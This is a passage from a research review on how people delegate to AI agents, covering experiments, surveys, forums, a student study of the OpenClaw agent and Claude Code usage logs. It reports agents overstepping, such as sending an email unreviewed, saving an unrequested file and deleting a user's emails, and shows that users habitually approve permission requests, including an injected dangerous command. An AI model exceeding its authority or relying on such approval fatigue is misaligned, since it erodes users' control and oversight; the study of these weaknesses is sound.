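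Frank and Otterbring think an AI that buys things by itself makes people feel powerless. In an experiment with 241 people, feelings of power statistically explained part of the effect on intention. But participants rated their intention before their power, so they may have described themselves as powerless to justify an answer they had already given. One of the statements about power was that they could get the AI to listen to them. An AI that buys without asking gives people less chance to be heard, so agreement with that statement partly measures whether they understood the description.

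The preference for notification weakened when good products were selling out quickly, as on Black Friday. Frank and Otterbring found this in a choice experiment with 417 people and another experiment with 221. In the second, feelings of power no longer explained the difference between the two versions. The researchers argue that shoppers in a hurry see the AI's autonomy as an advantage over other shoppers. A simpler explanation is that a notification isn't much use if the camera has sold out by the time the user reads it.

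The group-chat experiment, by contrast, found no reliable effect of autonomy on its own. One reason for the difference may be that the shopping AI could spend its user's savings on a camera they didn't want, whereas the risk with the chat agent was embarrassment.

### Agreement with the AI's decisions and reasons

An AI's role may also affect what people want from it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people prefer an AI that reaches the decisions they favour or one that shares their reasons, and whether that preference changes when the AI acts for them.

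The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers that the researchers had matched to their answers. In one dilemma, the user must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for an important presentation. For a participant who values friendship more than achievement, the adviser that agreed with both their decision and reasons said to go because the friend needed them there. The adviser that agreed only with the decision also said to go, but because handling both commitments would build the participant's reputation. The adviser that agreed only with the reasons said to stay at home because the participant would be too exhausted to be good company.

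For each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. Later they considered new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. They could consult an adviser, let it draft a message for them to review, let it act on their behalf, or refuse all three advisers.

| Choice | Refused all advisers | Chose decision and reasons | Chose decision only | Chose reasons only |
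|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a dilemma | Not an option | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Consult on a personal task | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Consult on a task affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Let it draft advice to a friend | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Let it act on a personal task | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Let it act on a task affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

The last three columns cover only choices where the participant picked an adviser. Overall, people refused all the advisers in 12 per cent of choices about consulting one and 38 per cent of choices about letting one act. The tasks were the same, so this is good evidence that people are warier of letting an adviser act than of consulting one. The figure for drafting is harder to compare because the drafting tasks were different.

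When asking for advice, people preferred the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view that still starts from what they care about. But the researchers used the questionnaire to infer which decision each person favoured, and people do not always act on their values. Nearly nine in ten participants put caring for others above personal success. In the four dilemmas between these values, the adviser that shared only their reasons would usually have recommended the self-interested option and given an unselfish reason for it. For instance, it told them to take a better-paid job at an unethical company because they could improve the company from inside. Some people may have liked this adviser because it gave them an excuse to do what they already wanted.

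The preference disappeared when people considered new tasks. The adviser that agreed with them completely gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that shared only their reasons. Park and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to an AI's decisions when it will act for them. The results don't support this very well, because when people chose an AI to act for them, they picked each of the three advisers about a third of the time, as they would have at random. The change may also be partly due to the design, because participants could open a reminder of each adviser's decisions in the earlier dilemmas, but not of its reasons.

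People were therefore little more willing to delegate to an AI they agreed with. The adviser that matched their values in both respects had no advantage when it was going to act, and people wanted none of the three more than a third of the time.

Park and colleagues also tested whether people are more reluctant to let an AI handle tasks that reflect on who they are. The personal tasks were settling a disagreement, answering a hostile comment and apologising to a friend. The others were dividing $1,000 among charities, choosing job candidates and moderating a forum. People refused to let an AI act in 37 per cent of choices about personal tasks and 40 per cent of choices about the others. Identity may still matter, because the other tasks had more serious consequences for other people. Someone might refuse to let an AI write an apology because it should come from them, and refuse to let it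 reject job candidates because that seems unfair. These two kinds of reluctance could produce similar refusal rates. Separating them would require a task that involves neither identity nor serious consequences for others, such as choosing a desk lamp.

People who clearly ranked one value in a dilemma above the other were more reluctant to let an AI write for them. The third of people with the clearest rankings refused a draft in 41 per cent of choices, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the least clear rankings. The groups did not reliably differ when the AI would act rather than write, perhaps because many people in every group refused. All these choices were hypothetical.

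### Human names, voices and manners

Designers can suggest a role without naming one by giving an AI a human name, voice or conversational style. *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* examined how this affects whether people delegate writing to AI. In a survey of 1,007 people, those who saw AI as more human-like and more trustworthy were more willing to let it write for them. Their willingness did not depend on how intelligent they thought it was.

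The researchers then ran an experiment in which 397 people completed personal and professional writing tasks with AI systems that differed in how human-like they were. People who used the more human-like systems trusted them more, prompted them more often and adopted more of their text, especially in professional tasks. Adopting the text is better evidence of delegation than a stated intention to delegate. It is also better evidence than frequent prompting, because people also prompt again when they dislike an answer.

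Participants tended to underestimate how much of the text came from the AI, particularly in professional tasks and when the system was more human-like, so they may have delegated more than they realised.

A name may have the opposite effect. *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023) reports two online experiments that used a card game with three prizes, $1, $2.40 and $4, among 35 cards. Only the $1 card was visible at the start. Participants could pay to search for the others, and a higher chance of success cost more. The best strategy was to pay 90 cents for a 60 per cent chance of seeing all the cards, which gave an expected payoff of $1.90 after the fee.

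Alternatively, they could delegate the search to an assistant for free. The assistant chose the $2.40 card if it succeeded and the $1 card if it failed. A good assistant succeeded 80 per cent of the time, for average earnings of $2.12, and a poor one 60 per cent of the time, for $1.84. To maximise their average earnings, people should have used the good assistant but not the poor one.

The researchers described the assistant as either virtual or human and gave it a male name, a female name or no name. In general, participants delegated more to virtual assistants than to human ones with the same success rate, consistent with the earlier evidence that people are more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. When the assistant performed well, giving it a name reduced delegation to virtual assistants but increased delegation to human ones. When it performed poorly, people delegated less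 to a virtual assistant with a male name than to one with a female name or no name. These effects appeared only among women.

Yang and colleagues treat delegation to the poor assistant as a mistake, but it could also be a reasonable way to avoid risk. Participants who paid 90 cents for a search and failed were left with 10 cents, while those whose assistant failed still got $1. Delegating to the poor assistant avoided that risk and cost only 6 cents on average. Refusing the good assistant was harder to justify, since it cost 22 cents on average and brought more risk. The name's effect on delegation to good assistants is therefore clearer evidence that presentation can lead people to choose badly.

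The other experiment tested whether using a virtual assistant affects people's later choices between men and women. After using a virtual assistant that had a male name and performed poorly, people were less likely to choose a male human assistant. This effect appeared mainly among women. Yang and colleagues found little other evidence of such effects.

Presenting the AI as human-like made people use it more for writing but less in the card game. Conversation is a large part of writing with an AI, so a friendly manner may help there, whereas the card game showed only a name and a known success rate. Researchers who combine names, voices and conversational style into one measure of "human-likeness" could miss such differences.

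People who live with an AI may also become uneasy if it seems too human. *Trojan horse or useful helper?* (Uysal, Alavi and Bezençon, 2022) surveyed 238 people who used smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo at home. Those who saw more of a mind in the device trusted it more, but they also felt a greater threat to human identity, the worry that machines might replace people and make them less special. People who felt this threat were more worried about privacy, and those worries were associated with lower satisfaction and well-being. The pattern was stronger among people who had a close, long relationship with the device.

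Uysal and colleagues followed the survey with a field experiment with 601 users. They made some users more aware of how the devices handle data, taught others how to deal with the problem and asked a third group to take action to protect their data. All three measures weakened the link between identity threat and feeling powerless, so better knowledge or action can help people who feel threatened. The experiment did not vary how human the devices seemed, so the claim that human-likeness causes the threat still rests on correlations.

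Other research suggests the opposite. Uysal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poushneh in which a human-like personality made people feel more in control of their assistant. Frank and Otterbring cite a 2020 study of 180 people by Voorveld and Araujo, who found that people worried less about their autonomy when a virtual assistant had a human name, even though it also persuaded them more.

### Experts and experts' helpers

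Few experiments have separated expertise from the other parts of a role. Research on job titles for service chatbots suggests that a title's effect may depend on how critical the task is. Frank and Otterbring also cite a 2022 study of automated investment advice by von Walter and colleagues. People who believed that AI is intellectually superior to humans were more likely to take the advice, but only if they thought the decision was complex. A specialist label might similarly help most with decisions that people find difficult. But the study concerned people's beliefs about AI in general, and a company can't create that belief just by calling its product an expert.

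A company can also present an AI as helping a human expert. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Baldauf and colleagues, who found that patients were willing to use AI self-diagnosis apps to supplement professional medical advice. Frank and Otterbring cite a much larger study of autonomous vehicle services, in which Osburg and colleagues sorted consumers into four groups. Three of the groups wanted some form of human supervision. Such findings have encouraged the view that people accept AI more readily when it assists a professional than when it replaces one.

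Neither finding shows that the wording is responsible. Unlike "This AI diagnoses you," "This AI assists your doctor" also implies that a doctor will see the result and can reject it, and that the patient can complain to someone if it is wrong. A patient who prefers the second description may be responding to how power is divided between the doctor and the AI rather than to the word "assists."

The sizes of the effects fit this interpretation. Changing "tool" to "teammate" lowered intention by about a third of a point once perceptions of the AI's mind were held constant, while letting the AI buy the camera lowered it by more than a point. The comparison is rough because the participants and products were different. A better test would give the doctor the same power to reject the AI's diagnosis in every version and change only whether the description calls the AI an assistant, a colleague or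 a specialist. If acceptance stayed the same, the benefit of "assisting" would seem to come from the doctor's authority.

The distinction also matters for honesty. A hospital that says its AI assists doctors is claiming that doctors make the decisions. If the doctors approve nearly all of the AI's output without reading it, patients who accepted the AI on that basis will have been misled.

### Digital twins and proxy agency

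In engineering, a digital twin is a computer model of a particular object, such as a jet engine, updated with sensor data. Some people now use the term for an AI that imitates a person and can answer or act in their place. Critics can object that the label overstates the likeness. Engineers can check a model of an engine against measurements, but an AI's imitation of a person is based only on what that person has written, chosen or said about themselves. The AI also has to predict decisions that the person hasn't made yet and might change their mind about.

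The available evidence suggests that an AI built from a small amount of personal data resembles the person only loosely. Park and colleagues built each participant's advisers from a 21-item questionnaire, and they warn that values measured this way need not match the decisions a person would make. Guo and colleagues found in their privacy experiment that past choices can be a weak guide to new ones, so even an AI that copied someone's past choices perfectly could be wrong about the next one. AI systems with years of someone's messages may do much better, but a closer imitation still would not show what the person would have agreed to. For example, the hosts in Lisbon might take an acceptance from the traveller's "twin" as a promise, when the traveller has never seen the invitation.

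No experiment described so far has compared a stand-in with a separate assistant while keeping everything else the same. The group-chat agent was always a stand-in, and Guo and colleagues compared an AI assistant with a person.

An untested theory about such agents builds on proxy agency, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for getting what one wants through someone else's actions. It proposes that when an AI acts on a user's preferences, the user may experience the action as their own. Delegating to a highly personalised agent would then feel less like giving up control, and the control premium should shrink as the agent becomes more like its user.

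Some findings are compatible with it. In the writing experiment, people underestimated the AI's contribution, as they might if they had come to see its words as their own. In the experiments on servants and partners, the results depended on how much people saw the AI as part of themselves. But the writing experiment varied how human the AI seemed, not how well it knew the user, and people may have misjudged its contribution simply because they did not keep track of it.

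Suraci and colleagues found reluctance towards an algorithm that imitated its users, which counts against the proposal. If personalised decisions felt like their own, people should have had little reason to resist the algorithm. But they may have doubted that it knew their preferences, in which case its choices would not have felt like theirs. Researchers could test the proposal by having an agent make the same choice for everyone, telling only some participants that it had relied on their past decisions, and then asking all participants who they felt had made the choice.

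## Surveys of what people say they would hand over

An experiment on delegation usually covers only a few tasks, because researchers have to build or describe an agent for each one. In a survey, they can ask the same person about booking flights, managing money and coping with distress. But the answers are only stated intentions, and they depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

### Nine areas of everyday life

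In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey ran between April and July 2026. The researchers chose 45 tasks, five from each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly selected task per area, which gave 2,601 ratings.

Participants imagined that an AI could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would want the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). They also said how much they would pay for an automated version.

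| Area | Average amount people wanted AI to do (0–4) | Median one-off payment |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 |

Work, physical health and creative work are within 0.03 points of each other, so their order near the bottom means little. Each average also depends on which five tasks the researchers picked. But mental health stands out, because people wanted the AI to do nothing in 32 per cent of ratings.

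People disagreed more than the averages show, especially about money. In personal finance, 18.7 per cent of answers were "none", the second-highest share of any area, and 17.0 per cent were "the entire amount", the third-highest. An agent that did a moderate amount for everyone would suit neither group.

People would not pay most for the tasks they most wanted to hand over. Travel had the highest average rating but tied with mental health for the lowest price, while work had the highest price and a fairly low rating. Perhaps people expect a work agent to earn back its cost. Those who expected an agent to save them money were willing to pay more for it.

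Participants trusted a human worker (3.41 out of 5) or a team of a human and an AI (3.43) more than an AI agent alone (3.02). This seems to conflict with the laboratory experiments in which people delegated to an AI more readily than to a person, but many of the survey's tasks were more personal than choosing lotteries or forecasting. Someone can also trust a person to do a job well and still dislike depending on them.

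### Trust and the missing effect of privacy

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each attitude related to the amount of automation people wanted, holding the other attitudes constant. They used the 2,366 ratings from the 263 people who had answered all the relevant questions, and adjusted for the area of life, the task and characteristics such as age and income.

| Factor | Change in automation wanted | 95% confidence interval |
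|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, per point | +0.473 | 0.420 to 0.526 |
| Wanting the AI to lead, per point | +0.200 | 0.140 to 0.260 |
| Having used AI for the task before | +0.164 | 0.075 to 0.253 |
| Expected savings, per point | +0.074 | 0.034 to 0.113 |
| Worry that life would be less fulfilling, per point | −0.077 | −0.120 to −0.034 |
| Privacy concern, per point | +0.003 | −0.036 to 0.043 |

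A four-point rise in trust, from the lowest level to the highest, would add about 1.9 points of automation, twice the gap between travel and mental health. The coefficient for wanting the AI to lead is less informative, because someone who wants an AI to take charge of a task will almost inevitably want it to do more of the task.

The coefficient for privacy concern is close to zero (p = .862), and the large sample makes this estimate fairly precise. Even at the edge of the confidence interval, going from no concern to extreme concern would reduce the automation people wanted by only about 0.14 points. So privacy concern had almost no association with delegation among people who were alike on the model's other variables.

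However, trust was one of those respects. Suppose a traveller suspects that an agent's provider will sell their itinerary, so they trust the agent less and want it to do less. The analysis compares this traveller with someone who trusts the agent equally little because it makes mistakes. If both want the same amount of automation, privacy concern gets a coefficient of zero, even though it is the reason the traveller wants less automation.

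General attitude to AI also had a small, non-significant coefficient (0.028). People's opinion of AI presumably affects whether they use it, so trust probably accounts for much of that effect too. Leaving trust out of the analysis would show how much of the privacy effect trust accounts for, but not whether worry about privacy lowers trust or distrust makes people worry.

Adjusting for the area of life removes another part of the link between privacy concern and demand for automation. Mental health had the lowest demand for automation and tied with personal finance for the highest privacy concern, at 3.32 out of 5. If privacy concern makes people avoid AI for mental health in general, this analysis attributes that effect to the area rather than to privacy.

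The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI. About 62 per cent had a positive attitude to it, and 88 per cent considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. People whose privacy concerns had kept them from ever using AI could not take part. The privacy questions covered sharing data with third parties and inferring sensitive information, which are mostly worries about the provider. They did not directly cover an agent telling the dinner hosts about a hospital appointment. In the group-chat experiment, where an agent could reveal secrets in this way, withholding them raised willingness by about a point.

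### Asking for the final say

Wheeler and colleagues argue that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work but a person keeps authority over important decisions. Part of their evidence comes from an open question about how people would like the AI to do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2 per cent included a request for help or collaboration, 48.0 per cent included a request for the AI to do the task itself, and about a quarter included both.

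But participants explicitly kept review, approval or final authority for the person in only 8.8 per cent of answers (about 190). One participant, for example, wanted a scheduling AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

These answers show that some people want bounded autonomy, but not that most do. Someone who asks for help with a task has not said who should make the final decision, and some participants may have assumed the AI would check with them. The question also went only to people who wanted at least some automation, so it left out those most determined to keep control.

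Far more people choose to approve an AI's decisions before it acts when a survey offers that option. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, from the research organisation the Collective Intelligence Project, covers seven rounds of surveys about AI with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In the sixth round, about eight in ten of the more than a thousand participants preferred AI systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if asking makes the systems slower. These settings included handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, according to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*.

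The difference between 8.8 and 80 per cent partly reflects the higher stakes and partly the format of the questions. The open question required people to think of approval themselves, whereas the sixth round offered it as an option whose only drawback was a delay that nobody experienced. In the group-chat experiment, people who had to approve every message were not reliably more willing to use the agent than people who could not stop any messages.

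Participants also wanted help when something goes wrong. Of those who used AI daily for work, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in after an AI error. Three-quarters of respondents considered automatic refunds for an AI's financial mistakes very important. Such protections could make people more willing to delegate without giving them more control over the agent. But almost everyone will say yes to a free safeguard, so these figures don't show how much people would pay for one or how long they would wait for a human to respond.

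### What people conclude after discussing agents

Most people who answer surveys about AI agents haven't thought much about them. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab tries to correct for this with deliberative polling. Researchers survey participants before and after they read balanced briefing material, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts.

In October 2024, the lab and Meta held a forum with about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. About 1,000 others answered both surveys but did not join the discussions. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a research brief from Stanford CDDRL, which houses the lab, summarises the results.

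Participants considered 19 proposals about how agents should behave. They preferred letting users actively choose whether an agent remembers their past behaviour to having memory on by default or asking for permission once. They also wanted an agent to ask clarifying questions before producing anything and to tell users which tasks the agent had completed. Participants found it more acceptable for an agent to help with a relationship if the other person knew about it.

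Deliberation changed some views, mostly in favour of AI. Afterwards, fewer people agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents save companies time and help people to be creative. But fewer agreed that AI will make people less lonely. Participants also used AI more after the forum. Comparing them with people who only answered the surveys helps to separate the effect of the forum from that of outside events, but it can't show whether information, discussion or simply spending time on the subject made the difference.

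A second forum, in November 2025, brought together 503 people from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or gave them control, for instance by asking for approval before finalising an action. These findings show what conditions participants set, but not whether the discussion changed their minds.

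Participants in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They liked agents that adapt to their culture but wanted them to ask about it instead of inferring it from location or language. Participants were therefore willing to give an agent personal information for a purpose they understood, and preferred to supply it themselves.

Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies collaborated on this forum, and all of them may benefit if people accept agents. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing material for balance. But the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that people will use agents, so the forum was better suited to learning what conditions people would set than how many would refuse.

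### What workers want and what they think AI needs

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers first talked about their work in a short recorded interview, then rated 844 tasks from their own jobs, such as analysing a loan applicant's finances. The researchers prompted them to consider job losses and how much they enjoyed each task before rating it.

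Workers rated how much they wanted each task fully automated, on a scale where 3 means "moderately" and 5 means "entirely". The average was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of tasks, but 4 or more for only 7.1 per cent. The most common reason workers gave for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, although this correlation was weak (−0.28). In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks averaged above 3. These results and the worry about fulfilment in the survey of everyday tasks suggest that some people keep a task because they like doing it, however good the AI is.

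The researchers also measured human involvement on a five-level scale, from H1, where the AI does the task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. The middle level, H3, is an equal partnership, and it was workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2 per cent). According to a blog post about the study by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), H2 was the most common choice in 35.6 per cent of occupations, H4 in 16.3 per cent and H1 in 1.9 per cent. H5 was the most common choice only among editors.

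Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the tasks. Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9 per cent of tasks, and workers chose a higher level for 47.5 per cent. The gap was two levels for 16.4 per cent of tasks, according to the project's website, the Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. The researchers conclude that workers generally want more human agency than experts think necessary, which could cause friction as AI improves.

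The wording of the question makes this conclusion less certain. Workers said how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively, not how much involvement they wanted. A worker who chose H4 may want to stay in charge, or may think the AI would fail without help. Of the 28 per cent of workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI, 45 per cent did not trust its accuracy or abilities, which supports the second reading for at least some of them.

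The quiz experiment in Delaware separated overconfidence from a preference for control by measuring beliefs first. A survey could do the same by asking workers how well an AI would do the task alone, and then how involved they would want to be if it did the task perfectly. Workers who only doubted the AI should become more willing to delegate as it improves, while those who valued their own part in the work might not. Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much collaboration a task would need, so their measure of "desired collaboration" could reflect either doubts about the AI or a wish to stay involved.

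### Doctors, teachers and companions in 35 countries

*Who lets AI take over?*, by Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), covers far more people but only four roles. It uses answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, whom Ithra, a Saudi cultural centre, surveyed in July and August 2023. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement about each role. The table gives the average and range across countries, and the researchers' estimates for men and women with otherwise average characteristics.

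| Role and what people would accept | Average who agreed | Range between countries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion: support in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8–89.2% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| Mental health adviser: talking through a minor problem | 60.6% | 33.0–85.9% | 71.3% | 63.6% |
| Teacher: teaching the respondent's child | 49.8% | 24.9–77.4% | 56.7% | 43.0% |
| Doctor: diagnosing the respondent | 45.3% | 25.6–71.3% | 49.3% | 34.8% |

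Yankouskaya and colleagues interpret this order as a hierarchy of the roles people are willing to delegate. But the statements differ in more than the role. Someone who uses a "companion" for day-to-day tasks might be thinking of a program that sets reminders, and talking through a minor problem with a chatbot leaves all the decisions to the user. Letting an AI diagnose you gives it much more authority. The order may reflect the usual preference for advice over delegation as well as people's views of doctors and teachers.

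This could also explain why mental health ranks above medicine here but below physical health among the American participants. The American survey asked how much of each task the AI should do, and its tasks included support for emotional distress. A person might be willing to discuss a bad week with a chatbot but not want it to take over their emotional support. The surveys also took place three years apart and in different countries, so wording may be only part of the explanation.

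Trust predicted willingness in this survey too, although the question was about trust in online information rather than in AI. As trust rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, estimated willingness to accept an AI doctor rose from 30.4 to 54.5 per cent, and to accept an AI companion from 82.0 to 90.8 per cent. The paper describes the trust scale inconsistently, giving 5 as complete trust but also stating that higher scores mean less trust. The conclusion therefore holds only if the researchers coded the answers in the right direction, though other studies also suggest a positive link.

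Optimism about the future made a smaller difference, between 5 and 11 percentage points depending on the role. Loneliness had almost no effect, even on willingness to use an AI companion, where the difference was 0.2 points. If most people read "companion" as a helper with daily tasks, lonely people would have little reason to want one more than others do.

Women were less willing than men to accept AI in each of the four roles, and the gap stayed about the same at every level of trust and optimism. In the October 2024 forum, however, gender did not consistently affect how people rated the proposals about how an agent should behave. Men and women may therefore agree on the rules for agents but differ in how willing they are to use one.

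After the researchers adjusted for gender, trust and the other personal factors, the gap between the most and least willing countries was still nearly 30 percentage points. Egypt was among the most willing and France among the least. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that trust in institutions, shortages of doctors and teachers, and national enthusiasm for technology may explain the differences, but their analysis included no measures of these. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which would raise their figures for all four roles.

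The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues give some support to the idea that institutions matter. About one in three participants in Asia generally trust AI companies, while their confidence in government is lower. Europeans trust public institutions and regulation more than technology companies. A promise of government oversight might therefore reassure people in Europe more than in Asia.

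### Why headline figures vary so widely

Survey estimates of people's willingness to hand tasks to AI depend on how much of the work has to be handed over to count. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey of Americans, respondents wanted the AI to do at least some of the work in 84 per cent of ratings across all tasks, and at least a moderate amount in 66 per cent. They wanted it to do "a lot" or everything in 41 per cent, and everything in only 15 per cent.

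Answers also depend on what people compare the AI with. In the sixth round of the Global Dialogues, 38 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project reports a similar 36.6 per cent from the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. But its review *Democracy and AI* gives 58 per cent for "local elected representatives". The word "local" and the mix of participants may each explain some of the difference.

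These figures don't show that people want AI to govern them. Respondents in the sixth round trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, while elected representatives were among the institutions they trusted least, so agreement may reflect their opinion of politicians more than their opinion of AI. In the same round, almost nobody reported letting an AI handle their finances.

The results also depend on who is surveyed. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Most also wanted more say in how AI is used in their own lives. The participants in Wheeler and colleagues' study, who had all used AI, were mostly positive about it. Because Pew asked about feelings and Wheeler and colleagues asked about tasks, the same person could be worried about AI in general and still want it to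 book a flight.

Even a well-worded survey can fail to predict what people do. Shao and colleagues compared workers' answers with records of how people used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use. Shao and colleagues infer that use lags behind demand, but the share may also be low because some of these occupations employ few people, or because a worker who wants an agent to do a whole task gets little from a chatbot that only helps with it. To find out how well stated wishes predict delegation, researchers would have to give the same workers a capable agent and record which tasks they handed over.

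## How people supervise working agents and what they miss

People who say they would delegate a task may feel differently once an agent has done it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, for five tasks. All the students had used ChatGPT but had little or no experience with agents that act for the user.

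### What students wanted to approve

The agent had to find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two busy days, and work out which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The researchers had invented the documents. The agent actually sent the emails, though to a test account, without showing them to the student first. After each task, students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

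| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students were fairly happy for the agent to do four of the tasks without asking, but they wanted to approve the email significantly more than any other task. They also trusted the agent less with the email than with the deadline, the internships or the assignment.

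All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, dissatisfaction with an agent that did the work competently but went further than the user would have allowed if asked. With the schedule, the reaction was milder, as eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file on the computer as well as answering them.

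The evidence that regret came from overstepping and not from poor work is good but not conclusive. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some students may have been unhappy with its content. The researchers asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, and a student could call the sending risky without regretting it. The task was to have an email written and sent, so the agent was following instructions. One student admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. The agent overstepped an expectation that nobody had stated. The unrequested schedule file is a clearer example of an agent exceeding its authority.

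Pochampally and colleagues had classed the assignment as the task with the highest stakes, yet it was the one students least wanted to approve themselves. They suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. But the agent only named a file, which the student could check, and never submitted the assignment, so the comparison is partly between advice and action, as in the experiments on shopping. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. Every student also did the tasks in the same order.

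### What usage logs show

Logs from commercial products cover far more people and record real work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user chose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

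Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving individual actions and start watching the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may be right, but the rise in interruptions has a simpler explanation. People who approve each action can object by refusing it, but once they have approved everything in advance, they can object only by interrupting. The experienced users may therefore have objected no more often than the beginners. They may also have been doing harder work that needed more guidance. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's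 success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The count of interventions alone can't show whether the agent needed less correction or people paid less attention.

Logs are weak evidence of why people interrupt agents. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). In 7 per cent, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Claude inferred these reasons by reading the sessions, and nobody asked the users. A user who stops an agent out of nervousness may type the same words as one who has spotted an error.

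The figures on experience also depend on who kept using the product. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The figures for beginners include people who tried the agent and disliked it, but those for experts don't, so some of the rise in automatic approval could come from cautious people leaving. In the pricing experiment, where the same people played all five games, use of the algorithm fell with experience.

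A later, larger Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but it still leaves out people who refused to install the agent, for example because they were worried about their files. Outsiders can rarely check such figures. Anthropic has let three research groups analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

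Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of all the actions appeared to be irreversible. If the students are typical, people most want to approve those few actions, and an average over all actions shows almost nothing about how closely people watch those few.

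### Approval out of habit

Asking for approval protects users only if they would refuse a bad request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. The company published this figure to argue for replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had a commercial reason to stress how little attention people pay. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved a refusal, since users might have judged perfectly if 97 per cent were harmless.

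Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a command meant to be obviously dangerous. Six in seven testers approved the command, and only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were using an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose.

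Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue would explain the difference, but people who had reached 50 requests may also have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command.

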